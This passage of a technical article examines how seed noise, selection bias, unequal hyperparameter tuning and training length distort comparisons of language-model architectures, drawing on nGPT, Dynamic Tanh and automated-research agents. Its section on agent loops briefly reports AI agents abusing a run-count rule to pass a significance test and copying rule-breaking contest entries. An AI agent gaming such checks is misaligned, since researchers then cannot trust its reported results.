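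The team has to leave the first run out of the new average, because averaging it with seven new runs would still leave a bias of 0.0007 nats. Running all twenty designs once and the winner seven more times takes 27 runs, compared with 160 for running every design eight times. The second stage tests only one design, so it needs no correction for the number of designs screened, unless the winner fails and the team moves on to the runner-up.

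*MedForge-RSI* (2026) tests ways for a detector of faked medical images to learn from its errors. Its best configuration scored 87.0 in its first run, against about 79.5 for a control that did no learning, but two further runs scored 76.5 and 74.5. The paper averages all three, gets 79.3, and concludes that the configuration is no better than the control. Excluding the first run, which led to the configuration's selection, the average is 75.5, about four points below the control.

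Repeating a run with new random seeds does not remove the luck in how a design was programmed. Ning and colleagues measured this luck on 18 tabular classification tasks. AI agents wrote five programs for each of four ideas. The team selected the idea with the best average and kept its best program, then tested that program on new data alongside twelve new implementations of the same idea. One group of agents worked under tight limits, and the other worked more freely.

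| Average gain over the baseline (percentage points) | Limited agents | Freer agents |
|---|---|---|
| Selected program, on the data used to choose it | 0.72 | 1.48 |
| Same program, on new data | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Fresh implementations of the same idea | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Someone who reuses the code can expect roughly the result in the middle row, while someone who builds the idea from its description can expect the result in the bottom row. The averages depend heavily on a few tasks. On the median task, the selected program beat the fresh ones by only about 0.03 points. The amount of training data also changed between the first row and the second, which may explain some of the drop. The tasks are very different from language modelling, but the pattern is consistent with the re-tests, in which many designs did poorly after another team rebuilt them.

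### Selection over seeds and over papers

A team can also select among seeds of a single design. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) points out that the expected best score improves with the number of runs, so a team with more compute can report a better score for the same architecture. With noise of 0.003 nats, the best of five seeds is on average 0.0035 nats below the mean. If the new design gets five seeds and the baseline gets one, the comparison favours the new design by that amount. How often researchers do this on purpose is unknown, but it can also happen by accident, as in the single-seed comparison in "Three-Phase Transformer".

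The third kind of selection happens across the field, because teams rarely publish designs that failed. Suppose 1,000 teams each try one design, and 100 of the designs lower the loss by 0.005 nats while the other 900 do nothing. Each team trains the baseline and its design once, with noise of 0.003 nats, and publishes if the gain exceeds 0.0083 nats, the 5 per cent threshold from the previous section. About 22 working designs and about 22 useless ones pass.

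Half of the published gains are then false. The other half are exaggerated, since each is above 0.0083 and the true gain is 0.005. No reader could find the problem in any single paper, because each team ran one honest test. With six runs of each design, about 80 of the working designs would pass, and only about a fifth of the published gains would be false.

Direct evidence of this last kind of selection is the hardest to get, because unpublished failures leave no record. Such selection could explain the disappointing re-tests of published designs, but so could unsuitable training recipes and faulty reimplementations.

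### How open contests guard against luck

The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest open to any entry, requires entrants to do enough runs to show, at $p$ below 0.01, that their recipe's mean validation loss is at most 3.28. This test applies to each entry separately, so if participants submitted 100 recipes whose true mean was exactly 3.28, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one passed.

In Parameter Golf, OpenAI's contest of March and April 2026, a new record had to beat the current leader by at least 0.005 nats at $p$ below 0.01, and three runs were typically enough, according to Runpod, the cloud company that supplied computing for it. With three runs, a t-test at that level requires the average improvement to exceed 0.005 nats by about four standard deviations. An entry whose runs had a standard deviation of 0.001 nats would therefore need to average 0.009 nats below the leader.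 Comparing each entry with the current leader also limits selection bias to some extent, because a record that was partly lucky is harder for the next entrant to beat.

OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that the organisers reproduced every entry on the record leaderboard themselves. It also reports that some entries that broke the rules had unusually good scores, and that other participants' AI agents copied them. An error can lower a score far more than a lucky seed can, so the best results out of thousands are more likely than ordinary ones to contain errors.

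This problem may have affected the analysis of the contest's 2,037 pull requests (proposed entries). Paudel and Sheshappanavar compared the average scores of entries with and without each of 84 techniques. They then repeated the comparison among the 429 entries that scored below 1.10 bits per byte, with a Benjamini–Hochberg correction over the 70 techniques common enough to test. The apparent gain from GPTQ, a way of compressing the weights, fell from 0.155 to slightly below zero. GPTQ had looked good mainly because nearly all the later, stronger entries used it. However, the gain would have shrunk somewhat anyway, because selecting entries by their scores narrows the differences between them.

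Only n-gram backoff, which mixes the model's predictions with word-sequence counts, kept a large gain. Among the strong entries, which all scored below 1.10 bits per byte, those that used it averaged 0.080 lower than those that didn't, so their average must have been below 1.02. The best score that OpenAI verified before the deadline was 1.058, so the apparent gain depends heavily on unverified scores.

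On a modest budget, one speedrun team tried a couple of dozen changes with a single run each and dropped about a third because they were clearly worse. They dropped Dynamic Tanh at this stage, after it diverged at every starting value of $\alpha$ they tried. They gave most of the rest eight runs. Starting with single runs makes sense because one run is enough to reveal a large failure, though not to establish a small gain.

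The change that survived subtracts from each attention output the part that repeats the token's own value vector, with a learned strength for each head. The team reduced training from 1,440 steps to 1,410 and averaged a loss of 3.27865 over ten runs. Their $p$ of 0.0014 is consistent with a test against the 3.28 threshold, as the contest requires. The effect of the design is better judged against the old code at 1,410 steps, which averaged 3.28316. That gap of 0.0045 nats gives a $t$ of about 10, which would remain significant after correcting for thousands of designs.

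### Agents that run experiments in a loop

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an AI agent improves a small language model without supervision. The agent may edit one file to improve one metric, and each experiment has a fixed time limit (Fortune, 2026). If a five-minute run improves the metric, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* reports that one session of 126 experiments lowered the validation loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte.

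A loop like this will keep some useless changes. If no change has any effect, the $k$-th run is the best so far with probability $1/k$. Adding these probabilities over a baseline and 126 experiments gives

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{127} \approx 4.4$$

false improvements. Luck cannot explain most of the total gain, however. Chavarro Polania (2026), in *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining*, ran 613 experiments on a version of the same code. The results imply a seed noise of about 0.0025 bits per byte for the best recipe in ten-minute runs. At that noise, the luckiest of 126 runs would be about 0.0065 too good, less than a quarter of the 0.0282 that the agent gained.

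At least one kept improvement was luck. In simonpure's thread on the discussion site Hacker News, a commenter noticed that the last improvement in Karpathy's published plot came from changing the random seed from 42 to 137. Karpathy later noted that seed 137 did not help in another session, and that the gain from a 5 per cent warm-up had not reproduced either. Other changes, found on 12-layer models, held up better. Applied together to a 24-layer model, they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. That is good evidence that the changes help together, but it does not show that each of them helps.

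Testing everything on one seed can hide the problem. In Chavarro Polania's experiments, repeated runs of one recipe on the same seed typically differed by only about 0.0002 bits per byte, less than a tenth of the variation between seeds. Changing one setting, the share of training over which the learning rate falls, appeared to lower the loss by 0.0028 in ten-minute runs on a fixed seed. The 95 per cent interval was narrow, from 0.0015 to 0.0041, but it applied only to that seed. Over five seeds, the estimated reduction was 0.0013, and the interval ran from a reduction of 0.0052 to an increase of 0.0026. The two estimates are not strictly comparable because the five-seed experiment also included a second batch size.

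Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 runs by two agents on a version of the speedrun in which they could change the optimiser and training settings but not the architecture. Entries had to pass a significance test to prevent seed hacking, which means trying seeds until one gives a record. The agents tended to add components and rarely tried removing any. When the team had them remove some, one record improved by about 20 steps because some of the components were harmful. Luck may explain why the agents had kept those components, but some may also have helped when added and become harmful after later changes.

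The rules were stricter in Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which covers 153 attempts by 18 models in August 2026. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times on seeds it could not change, and their mean validation loss had to be below 3.27859. A recipe that only matched the 3.28 target would pass about once in a thousand claims. The number of runs was fixed at eight because earlier agents had abused it to pass the test.

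The stronger models handled noise more carefully. They tested borderline results on three seeds, ran eight only when the result looked worth it, and rechecked old components after each new record. In 42 attempts, the agent found that results varied much less when it repeated a seed than when it changed the seed, and several models then compared recipes on a shared seed. Sharing a seed helps only if the two recipes' losses are correlated across seeds, which repeating a single recipe does not test.

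Prime Intellect's ranking of the models also has a selection bias. For most models, the team started at least three attempts and continued only the best after about 24 hours. Two attempts by the same model typically differed by 54 steps at that point, which implies that the best of three would be about 40 steps better than average. A difference as small as the 10 steps between Claude Opus 5 (2,920) and Kimi K3 (2,930) is therefore no evidence that one model is better.

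When experiments take less compute, teams can test more designs, which produces more false improvements unless the number of confirmation runs grows too. Out of 1,000 useless designs with one run each, about 25 will pass a test for improvement at the 2.5 per cent level. If the team re-tests those 25 on fresh seeds at the same level, an average of 0.6 will pass again. With 10,000 useless designs, about 250 will pass the first test and 6 will pass both. To get back to 0.6, the team must make the second test ten times stricter, which takes about 1.7 times as many runs per candidate to keep the same power. A search ten times as large therefore needs about 17 times as many confirmation runs.

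Real improvements also become rarer as a search goes on, so a larger share of the apparent improvements are false. Ji and Ding (2026) found in *Rehearse* that, in public logs of automated research, 70 per cent of changes helped in the first two iterations, compared with 43 per cent from the sixth onwards.

Some loops now include the confirmation step. The agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), which works on spacecraft control problems, measures seed noise before it counts any change as an improvement. It then repeats the training that produced its best result on new seeds, using more seeds if the first is inconclusive, and reports the mean of the new runs instead of the original score.

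## Unequal tuning of the new design and the baseline

A comparison favors the new design if the baseline trained with worse settings. Suppose a team tries eight learning rates for its new layer but trains the baseline at a rate copied from an older paper. Extra runs reduce seed noise, and re-running the winner on fresh seeds removes selection bias, but the baseline has the same disadvantage in every run.

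The average gap over $n$ runs of each design can be written as

$$\text{gap} = (L^*_M - L^*_B) + (e_M - e_B) + \text{noise},$$

where $L^*$ is a design's loss at its best settings, $e$ is the extra loss from training it at other settings, and $M$ and $B$ stand for the modification and the baseline. The noise shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, while $e_M - e_B$ stays the same however many seeds the team runs. With enough repeats, the team will measure the wrong quantity very precisely.

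### Two designs with different best learning rates

If the learning rate is too low, the model is still far from its best when training ends. If it is too high, the updates overshoot. Plotted against the logarithm of the learning rate $\eta$, the final loss therefore forms a bowl, which near the bottom is roughly a parabola:

$$L(\eta) = L^* + c\left(\log_2 \frac{\eta}{\eta^*}\right)^2.$$

Here $\eta^*$ is the best learning rate and $c$ is the increase in loss when the learning rate is off by a factor of two. In an invented example, $c = 0.02$ nats for both designs. The baseline reaches a loss of 2.530 at its best rate of 0.001, and the modification reaches 2.535 at its best rate of 0.002, so the modification is slightly worse.

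| Learning rate | Baseline | Modification | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 2.550 | 2.615 | baseline, by 0.065 |
| 0.001 | 2.530 | 2.555 | baseline, by 0.025 |
| 0.002 | 2.550 | 2.535 | modification, by 0.015 |
| 0.004 | 2.610 | 2.555 | modification, by 0.055 |
| Each at its best | 2.530 | 2.535 | baseline, by 0.005 |

The loss curves cross at a learning rate of about 0.0015, so which design has the lower loss depends on whether the team trains above or below that rate. At 0.002, with seed noise of 0.003 nats and 25 runs of each design, the 95 per cent interval for the difference in loss would run from 0.013 to 0.017 nats in favour of the worse design.

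Searching both rates on a coarse grid leaves a smaller error. If each rate on the grid is double the last, the best rate can lie a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ from the nearest grid point. In this example, that raises the loss by up to 0.005 nats, which is as large as the true difference.

Inherited learning rates go wrong in a fairly predictable way, because the best rate depends on model size and training length. In *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*, Shigida, Hanin and Gromov (2026) studied nGPT, a transformer that keeps its weight vectors and activations at unit length. Its best learning rate changed with model width and fell roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of training tokens, so training on eight times as many tokens calls for about half the learning rate. They note that this matches earlier measurements on ordinary transformers.

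In the example, a learning rate that is wrong by a factor of 1.6 raises the loss by 0.01 nats, which is as large as many published gains. Under the cube-root rule, a team would make an error of that size if it took the baseline's learning rate from a run about a quarter as long.

### How much tuning small models need

Lourie and colleagues measured how hard it is to find good settings at different model sizes. For each run they drew random values for seven settings: the learning rate, the batch size, two momentum settings, the warm-up length, the weight decay and a constant in the position encoding. They kept the seeds fixed and trained on 32 tokens per parameter, so larger models also trained for longer.

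They then fitted a scaling law to the best runs at four sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters and checked its predictions on models of up to 268 million. With 4 random configurations per size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the results were still too erratic for a reliable fit. With 64, the law appeared but predicted the larger models poorly. It was accurate only with 256.

An eightfold increase in model size, with eight times the data, affects the loss much more than a new normalisation layer does. If 4 configurations per size are too few to show the effect of scale clearly, they are far too few to establish that a new architecture lowers the loss by 0.01 nats.

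Larger models were easier to tune. The share of random configurations within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9 per cent at 4 million parameters to 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Four random trials would therefore have a 28 per cent chance of including at least one such configuration at the smaller size and a 73 per cent chance at the larger. The smaller model would need 16 trials to reach 73 per cent.

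These shares depend on the ranges searched, which were very wide. The learning rate alone ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1, and an experienced researcher would not try most of those values first. But 0.1 bits per character is a loose target. At 4 to 5 characters per token, it is about 0.3 nats per token, thirty times the size of the gains in dispute.

Getting closer to the best loss takes many more trials, and how many depends on how many settings really matter. Near the optimum, the loss rises roughly as the square of the distance from the best settings. The configurations within $\delta$ of the best loss therefore fill an ellipsoid whose width grows as $\sqrt{\delta}$. If $\gamma$ directions matter,

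$$\text{share within } \delta \;\propto\; \delta^{\gamma/2}, \qquad \text{expected shortfall of the best of } m \text{ trials} \;\propto\; m^{-2/\gamma}.$$

Lourie and colleagues call $\gamma$ the effective number of hyperparameters and estimate that it drops to one as models grow. If $\gamma$ is one at 134 million parameters, about one in 20 random configurations comes within 0.01 nats of the best. If it is two at 4 million parameters, only about one in 380 does. Seed noise makes both figures less certain, because at a gap of 0.01 nats it is hard to tell a lucky seed from good hyperparameters.

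Comparisons of small models are therefore the most vulnerable to poor tuning, but they also need the least compute to tune properly. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. Giving each of two designs 256 trials at the smaller size would use less than 1 per cent of that compute. Larger models are less vulnerable, but 72 per cent of the random configurations at 134 million parameters still missed even the generous target.

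### A fixed recipe or equal tuning budgets

A team can deal with tuning in two defensible ways: train both designs under one fixed recipe, or give both the same tuning budget.

Training both designs with the same recipe measures the effect of adding the layer alone. This probably favoured the baseline in the large re-tests, but it can favour the new design in a paper that introduces a layer. If the inventors adjusted their training setup for months while watching the new design's loss, then ran the baseline once in that setup, the shared settings were tuned only for the new design. Readers therefore need to know how the recipe was chosen as well as that both designs used it.

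Equal tuning budgets compare designs after the same amount of searching. This puts designs with many sensitive settings at a disadvantage, and the size of the budget can decide which design wins. Suppose design A can reach 2.530 nats and has two effective hyperparameters, while design B can reach 2.510 and has four. Suppose also that random trials of each design give losses up to 0.2 nats above its best, distributed according to the formula above. After 16 trials each, the expected best losses are 2.542 for A and 2.553 for B. After 256 trials each, they are 2.531 and 2.521, so the ranking reverses. A team that uses equal budgets should therefore report the best loss at several budgets.

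An equal number of trials can also favor the baseline, because researchers know roughly where a standard transformer's best learning rate lies and can search a narrow range, while the inventors of a new layer may have to guess. Lourie and colleagues used unequal budgets for a similar reason when they compared pre-norm and post-norm. Post-norm was harder to tune, so they gave it four times as many configurations at two of their three sizes.

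With either method, the winning configuration needs runs on new seeds, because the design with more trials had more chances of a lucky run.

Unequal tuning does less harm when it favours the design that loses. In the Universal Transformer experiment described earlier, Narang and colleagues tuned only the losing design, which closed 62 per cent of its gap to the baseline. Part of that improvement may be luck, since five runs of the original configuration had a standard deviation of 0.036 nats, about seven times the baseline's.

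The search improved the model mostly by removing what was new about it, which also counts against the design. The only configurations that beat the first attempt repeated the model's single block 2 times instead of 16 and made the model slightly larger. Twenty-five trials over several settings are too few to rule out a better configuration that keeps the repetition. Still, a design that loses despite getting more tuning than the baseline is probably worse, at least for anyone with a similar budget.

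### The normalised transformer against a stronger baseline

The nGPT design has produced some of the largest gains that any architecture paper has reported, and they shrank considerably when another team strengthened the baseline. Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *nGPT*, proposed replacing the usual residual addition with

$$x \leftarrow \text{Norm}\big(x + \alpha \odot (\text{Norm}(F(x)) - x)\big),$$

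where Norm rescales a vector to length one, $F$ is an attention or feed-forward sublayer, and $\alpha$ is a learned vector of step sizes. The vectors that make up the weight matrices are also rescaled to length one after every training step. The residual stream thus moves over the surface of a sphere, and each sublayer pulls it part of the way towards a new point.

Loshchilov and colleagues trained models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and found that nGPT matched the baseline's loss with about 4 times fewer tokens on sequences of 1,000 tokens, 10 times fewer at 4,000 and 20 times fewer at 8,000. Each nGPT step took longer, by 80 per cent at 4,000 tokens, so training time at that length fell only about 5.6-fold.

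*nGPT: Normalized Transformer with Representation Learning on the Hypersphere* tuned only the learning rate, for both nGPT and the baseline. The search was most thorough at 0.5 billion parameters and the shortest sequences. Other configurations had fewer trials and followed the trend from those results, so the largest reported reductions in training steps rest on less tuning than the smallest. Tuning only the learning rate also favors nGPT, which uses no weight decay or warm-up. The baseline kept a weight decay of 0.1 and a warm-up of 2,000 steps, and tuning either might have improved it.

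The baseline also lacked QK-norm, although nGPT normalises its queries and keys. Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, added QK-norm to a 0.5-billion-parameter baseline and tuned its learning rate and batch size. They tried at least three learning rates for each batch size, made sure the best configuration lay in the middle of the grid, and interpolated between grid points. They ran a separate search for nGPT.

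| Comparison | Baseline | Tokens the baseline needs, relative to nGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Loshchilov and colleagues | no QK-norm, tuned learning rate | 4, 10 or 20 times, by sequence length |
| Franke and colleagues | no QK-norm | 1.8 times |
| Franke and colleagues | QK-norm, tuned learning rate and batch size | 1.29 times |

The last figure is about 1.18 when measured in time, because nGPT's steps took 9.6 per cent longer. In a separate test on 10 billion tokens, adding only QK-norm, a small and well-known layer, lowered the baseline's loss by 2.1 per cent. The whole of nGPT lowered it by 3.0 per cent, so QK-norm alone gave 70 per cent of the improvement. Franke and colleagues ran each design on one seed, but the losses were between 2.5 and 3 nats, so a 2.1 per cent reduction is at least 0.05 nats. That is well above the seed noise in any of the repeated-run experiments described earlier.

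Loshchilov and colleagues tested the role of QK-norm by removing it from nGPT. The validation loss barely changed, and they concluded that QK-norm does not explain nGPT's advantage. This is compatible with the finding that QK-norm provides much of the same benefit in an ordinary transformer, because normalising queries and keys again adds little once everything else has unit length. Removing a component from a new design therefore doesn't measure how much the baseline would gain from it.

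The stronger baseline explains only the drop from 1.8 to 1.29. Most of the drop from the original figures has some other cause. A coding error is unlikely to be the main one, because when Franke and colleagues repeated one of the original configurations, their results for both nGPT and the baseline without QK-norm matched the losses in the public version of the nGPT code. They suggest that differences in data, training length, settings or code may matter. The original runs repeated a dataset of about 9 billion tokens up to 50 times, while theirs never repeated any text. Their sequences were 2,000 tokens long, and the largest original savings were at 4,000 and 8,000. The original runs also stored the weight matrices in a 16-bit format, which may have hurt the baseline more than nGPT.

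Franke and colleagues were promoting their own design, which reached a factor of 1.4 against the same baseline, so they had some reason to want nGPT to do only moderately well. However, they did tune nGPT, and it still beat the baseline at every training length, though the gain was smaller.

Two of nGPT's inventors, Loshchilov and Ginsburg, have since reported a larger gain in *Training nGPT* (2026). They trained models with 1 to 30 billion parameters that combine attention with Mamba-2 layers (an alternative to attention) and send each token through only some of their feed-forward layers. nGPT's validation losses were 2.6 to 3.4 per cent lower than the baseline's. At the largest size, after a trillion tokens, nGPT reached a loss of 1.175 nats, compared with 1.211 for the baseline, and it matched the baseline's final loss with about half the tokens.

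Loshchilov and Ginsburg acknowledge that this comparison changes both the design and the way of training it. The baseline used the AdamW optimiser with settings recommended by the colleagues who supplied the models. The nGPT models used a modified optimiser, a different learning-rate schedule and peak learning rates chosen for each model size, with higher rates for some groups of weights.

They did isolate one setting in the new recipe, which controls how strongly the optimiser suppresses updates to weights with very small gradients. Within nGPT, the new value saved 15 to 20 per cent of the tokens, with the learning rate tuned at each size for the standard value. The baseline would then need 1.18 to 1.25 times as many tokens to make up for this setting alone, nearly as much as the 1.29 times that Franke and colleagues measured for the whole architecture.

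## How training length changes the comparison

Equal tuning makes a comparison fair only at the training length tested. Papers usually test a new layer in short runs, while the people who might adopt it train for much longer. Wen, Hall and colleagues note in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) that language models are trained on anywhere from about 20 tokens per parameter to more than 50 times as many. A gap of 0.01 nats at 20 billion tokens could be larger, smaller or reversed at 2 trillion.

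### Learning faster and ending lower

A modified model can finish ahead of the baseline because it learns faster, reaching any given loss on fewer tokens. It can also finish ahead because it has a lower limit, which is the loss a model of its size would reach with unlimited data. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by comparing runs at several training lengths, but not from a single pair of runs.

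For a fixed number of parameters, the Chinchilla scaling law reduces to a limit plus a data term. Suppose both designs follow it with the same exponent $b$:

$$L_{\text{base}}(D) = C + \frac{B}{D^b}, \qquad L_{\text{mod}}(D) = C' + \frac{B'}{D^b}.$$

Here $C = E + A/N^a$ is the baseline's limit. The modification's lead is then

$$\text{gap}(D) = (C - C') + \frac{B - B'}{D^b}.$$

The first part is the same at every training length, and the second shrinks toward zero as $D$ grows. Depending on their signs, the gap stays constant, shrinks, grows or crosses zero. The table shows the gap for four invented designs, calculated with the refitted Chinchilla constants. A positive gap means the modification has the lower loss, and brackets give the token-equivalent gain.

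| Pattern | How the modification differs | 2B tokens | 20B | 200B | 2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | limit 0.010 lower | 0.010 (3%) | 0.010 (8%) | 0.010 (20%) | 0.010 (57%) |
| Shrinking | data term 3.4% smaller | 0.028 (10%) | 0.012 (10%) | 0.005 (10%) | 0.002 (10%) |
| Growing | limit 0.015 lower, data term 1% larger | 0.007 (2%) | 0.011 (9%) | 0.013 (29%) | 0.014 (95%) |
| Crossing | limit 0.010 higher, data term 5% smaller | 0.031 (11%) | 0.008 (6%) | −0.002 (−4%) | −0.007 (−23%) |

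The design whose lead grows with training learns slightly more slowly than the baseline and would be behind it in any run shorter than about 390 million tokens. Under this formula, a design with a growing lead was always behind the baseline earlier in training.

The shrinking and crossing designs are hard to tell apart in short runs. Both lose more than half of their lead between 2 and 20 billion tokens. At 20 billion they differ by 0.004 nats, about one standard deviation of a single-run comparison when seed noise is 0.003. However, the shrinking design saves the same share of tokens at every length, while the crossing design falls behind the baseline at about 97 billion tokens. The two can be told apart sooner by token-equivalent gain than by the gap in nats, because the gain is steady for the shrinking design and has already dropped from 11 to 6 per cent for the crossing design.

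### What a steady saving is worth in a longer run

The shrinking design has the same advantage at every training length, since the baseline always needs 10 per cent more tokens to match it. Training on 1.1 times as many tokens multiplies the data term by $1.1^{-0.3658} = 0.966$, a reduction of 3.4 per cent. That reduction is 0.012 nats at 20 billion tokens, where the data term is 0.356 nats, and 0.0023 nats at 2 trillion, where the data term is 0.066 nats. With Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, the reductions are 0.013 and 0.003 nats.

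A shrinking gap in loss therefore doesn't by itself show that a new layer has failed. The layer that saves 10 per cent of training tokens saves 2 billion in the short training run and 200 billion in the long one, so it saves far more compute in the long one, even though the gap in loss there is only a fifth as large.

The smaller gap is much harder to measure. If seed noise stays at 0.003 nats, the formula for 80 per cent power gives one run of each design at 20 billion tokens, 6 at 200 billion and 28 at 2 trillion. Every tenfold increase in tokens multiplies the number of runs needed by about 5.4 and the compute for each run by ten. Repeating a 2-trillion-token run 28 times to confirm the gain from a new layer is impractical, so the evidence for a small, steady saving has to come from shorter runs and the trend across them.

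### Why each length needs its own finished run

Comparing designs at checkpoints saved from one long run of each design can rank them in the wrong order because of the learning-rate schedule, though this seems to be the way to test several training lengths with the least compute.

A cosine schedule that ends at a tenth of the peak learning rate is still at 87 per cent of the peak a quarter of the way through. A run planned to stop at that point would have lowered its rate to 10 per cent. While the rate is high, each update overshoots a little, so the weights keep moving around the values that would give the lowest loss, and this raises the loss. Much of the extra loss disappears when the rate falls. A mid-run checkpoint still includes it, so its loss is higher than a run planned for the same number of tokens could have reached.

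Comparing two designs at a checkpoint partway through training can favor the one that finishes with the higher loss, if one design loses more from overshooting than the other. Suppose the baseline's loss is $2.60 + 0.10r$ and the modification's is $2.59 + 0.13r$, where $r$ is the learning rate as a share of its peak, with no other progress during training. Halfway through the cosine schedule, $r$ is 0.55 and the modification is behind by 0.0065 nats. At the end, $r$ is 0.1 and the modification is ahead by 0.007 nats.

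Loss curves cross in real training runs too. Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten other optimisers and found that the curves could cross several times while the learning rate decayed. They credit Kaddour and colleagues (2023) with a similar observation from comparing optimisers on BERT- and T5-like models. In *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare two learning rates for one optimiser, Pion, on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The higher rate gave the worse loss for the first 29,100 of 48,584 steps, then finished with a loss 0.057 nats lower. A team that screened learning rates in the first half of training would have chosen the lower rate, and its comparison with any baseline would have been off by several times a typical published gain.

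Adding runs at a sixteenth and a quarter of the full length, each with a complete learning-rate schedule, takes 31 per cent more compute than the full-length run alone, much less than an extra seed at full length. Some teams hold the learning rate constant for most of training and lower it only near the end. They can branch off from one long run at several points and decay the rate separately in each branch. The branches share most of their training, so they are not independent repeats.

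The peak learning rate may also need retuning, because the best value falls as training gets longer. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) tuned each optimiser on 2.1 billion tokens and reused the settings for longer runs. When they retuned at 16.8 billion tokens, two optimisers, SOAP and D-Muon, closed some of their gap to the leader. They also found that AdamW's long-standing default for how quickly the influence of past gradient sizes decays was no longer the best choice. If a team tunes both designs at the shortest length, a gap that changes with training length may show only that one design's settings suited longer training less well.

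### Early and final losses in the 2021 re-test

In their re-test, Narang and colleagues trained every design five times at an eighth of the full length and once at full length, so the results can be compared at two lengths. The table gives the lead of some designs over the baseline at each length, in nats.

| Design | Early lead | Final lead |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | +0.015 | +0.017 |
| SwiGLU | +0.055 | +0.049 |
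| GLU (sigmoid in the gate) | +0.008 | +0.024 |
| Switch Transformer | +0.047 | +0.080 |
| Sigmoid activation, no gate | −0.109 | −0.029 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | −0.045 | +0.017 |
| Transparent attention | +0.001 | −0.036 |

All four patterns appear here. RMSNorm's lead barely changed, but because loss curves flatten as training goes on, the baseline would probably need more extra tokens to match it after longer training. The Switch Transformer's lead grew, as one might expect of a model that has five times the parameters and needs enough data to use them. The plain sigmoid activation's deficit shrank by almost three quarters.

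Mixture of softmaxes started 0.045 nats behind the baseline and ended 0.017 ahead. The early deficit is nearly six standard errors, so it is real. The final lead is less certain, because if full-length runs were as noisy as the early ones, a difference of 0.017 between two single runs would be about one standard deviation. The total change of 0.062 would be about three standard deviations, so the gap almost certainly changed, but mixture of softmaxes may not have overtaken the baseline. It is also almost 40 per cent slower, and with the same training time the baseline would probably still finish with a lower loss.

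By contrast, transparent attention, which adds weighted connections between encoder layers, fell behind the baseline with longer training. The two were level at the shorter length, so a paper based on that run could have reported parity in good faith. By the end, transparent attention's loss was 0.036 nats higher, about 2.4 standard deviations on the same assumption.

In these runs, the learning rate fell in proportion to one over the square root of the step number, whatever the planned length, so the shorter runs ended at 2.8 times the final rate of the longer ones. The schedule was the same for every design, but neither length ended with the steep decay that current recipes use. Some of the changes in the table might be smaller with that decay.

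### Dynamic Tanh and the amount of distinct text

*When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (Verma, April 2026) reports a much larger reversal for Dynamic Tanh (DyT). Verma trained GPT-2-style models with LayerNorm and with DyT on subsets of WikiText-103, using three seeds for each combination. These are the validation losses of the 64-million-parameter models after 5,000 steps.

| Distinct tokens | Passes over the text | LayerNorm | DyT | Change with DyT |
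|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 164 | 9.384 | 6.819 | −27.3% |
| 10 million | 16 | 4.260 | 4.510 | +5.9% |
| 50 million | 3.3 | 3.666 | 4.386 | +19.7% |
| 118 million | 1.4 | 3.631 | 4.313 | +18.8% |

These differences are too large to be explained by seed noise. On the largest set, the three LayerNorm runs had losses between 3.622 and 3.640, and the three DyT runs had losses between 4.290 and 4.346. The reversal also appeared on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, where DyT lowered the loss by 31.7 per cent with 1 million tokens and raised it by 14.6 per cent with 118 million.

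Every run in the table had 5,000 steps of 64 sequences with 512 tokens each, or 164 million tokens in all. Only the amount of distinct text changed, and with it the number of times the model saw each passage. DyT's move from ahead to behind across the table is therefore evidence more about overfitting than about training length.

The first row is an extreme case of overfitting. The LayerNorm model had a training loss of 0.12, so it had nearly memorised its million training tokens. Its validation loss of 9.38 is not far below the 10.82 that a model would get by assigning equal probability to every token in the vocabulary. DyT memorised less, with a training loss of 2.47, and had a lower validation loss, but both models are too poor to deploy. Stopping the LayerNorm run much earlier would almost certainly have lowered its validation loss too.

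Verma attributes the result to saturation. Once $|\alpha x|$ exceeds 2, the output of $\tanh(\alpha x)$ has a magnitude between 0.964 and 1, so large inputs become almost indistinguishable. In the 64-million-parameter models, 49 per cent of activations were in this range with 1 million distinct tokens, and 23 per cent with 118 million. In Verma's explanation, saturation limits how much a model can memorise, which helps when text is scarce and hurts when it is plentiful.

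Two of the supporting experiments fit this well. A version that clips values at −1 and 1 showed the same reversal, with a loss 33.4 per cent lower on the smallest set and 25.6 per cent higher on the largest. Dropout is a standard way to discourage memorising, and adding it to the LayerNorm model at a rate of 0.5 raised that model's loss on the largest set to 4.295, close to DyT's 4.313.

A third experiment is harder to interpret. Starting $\alpha$ at 3 instead of 0.5 cut DyT's penalty on the largest set from 42.0 to 15.5 per cent. Verma describes a larger $\alpha$ as a weaker bound, but for inputs of a given size it pushes more of them past the threshold, so it should increase saturation as the study defines it. A larger $\alpha$ also amplifies small inputs, so the improvement could equally come from faster early learning. The largest model, with 3.78 billion parameters, does not fit the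 simple account either. When it was trained on 118 million tokens, 80 per cent of its activations were saturated, yet its loss was 27.9 per cent higher than with LayerNorm.

One experiment in the study does vary training length. With 118 million distinct tokens, doubling the budget to 10,000 steps lowered the LayerNorm model's best loss from 3.631 to 3.388 and DyT's from 4.313 to 3.748. The gap nearly halved, from 0.68 to 0.36 nats, which looks as if DyT trains more slowly and was catching up.

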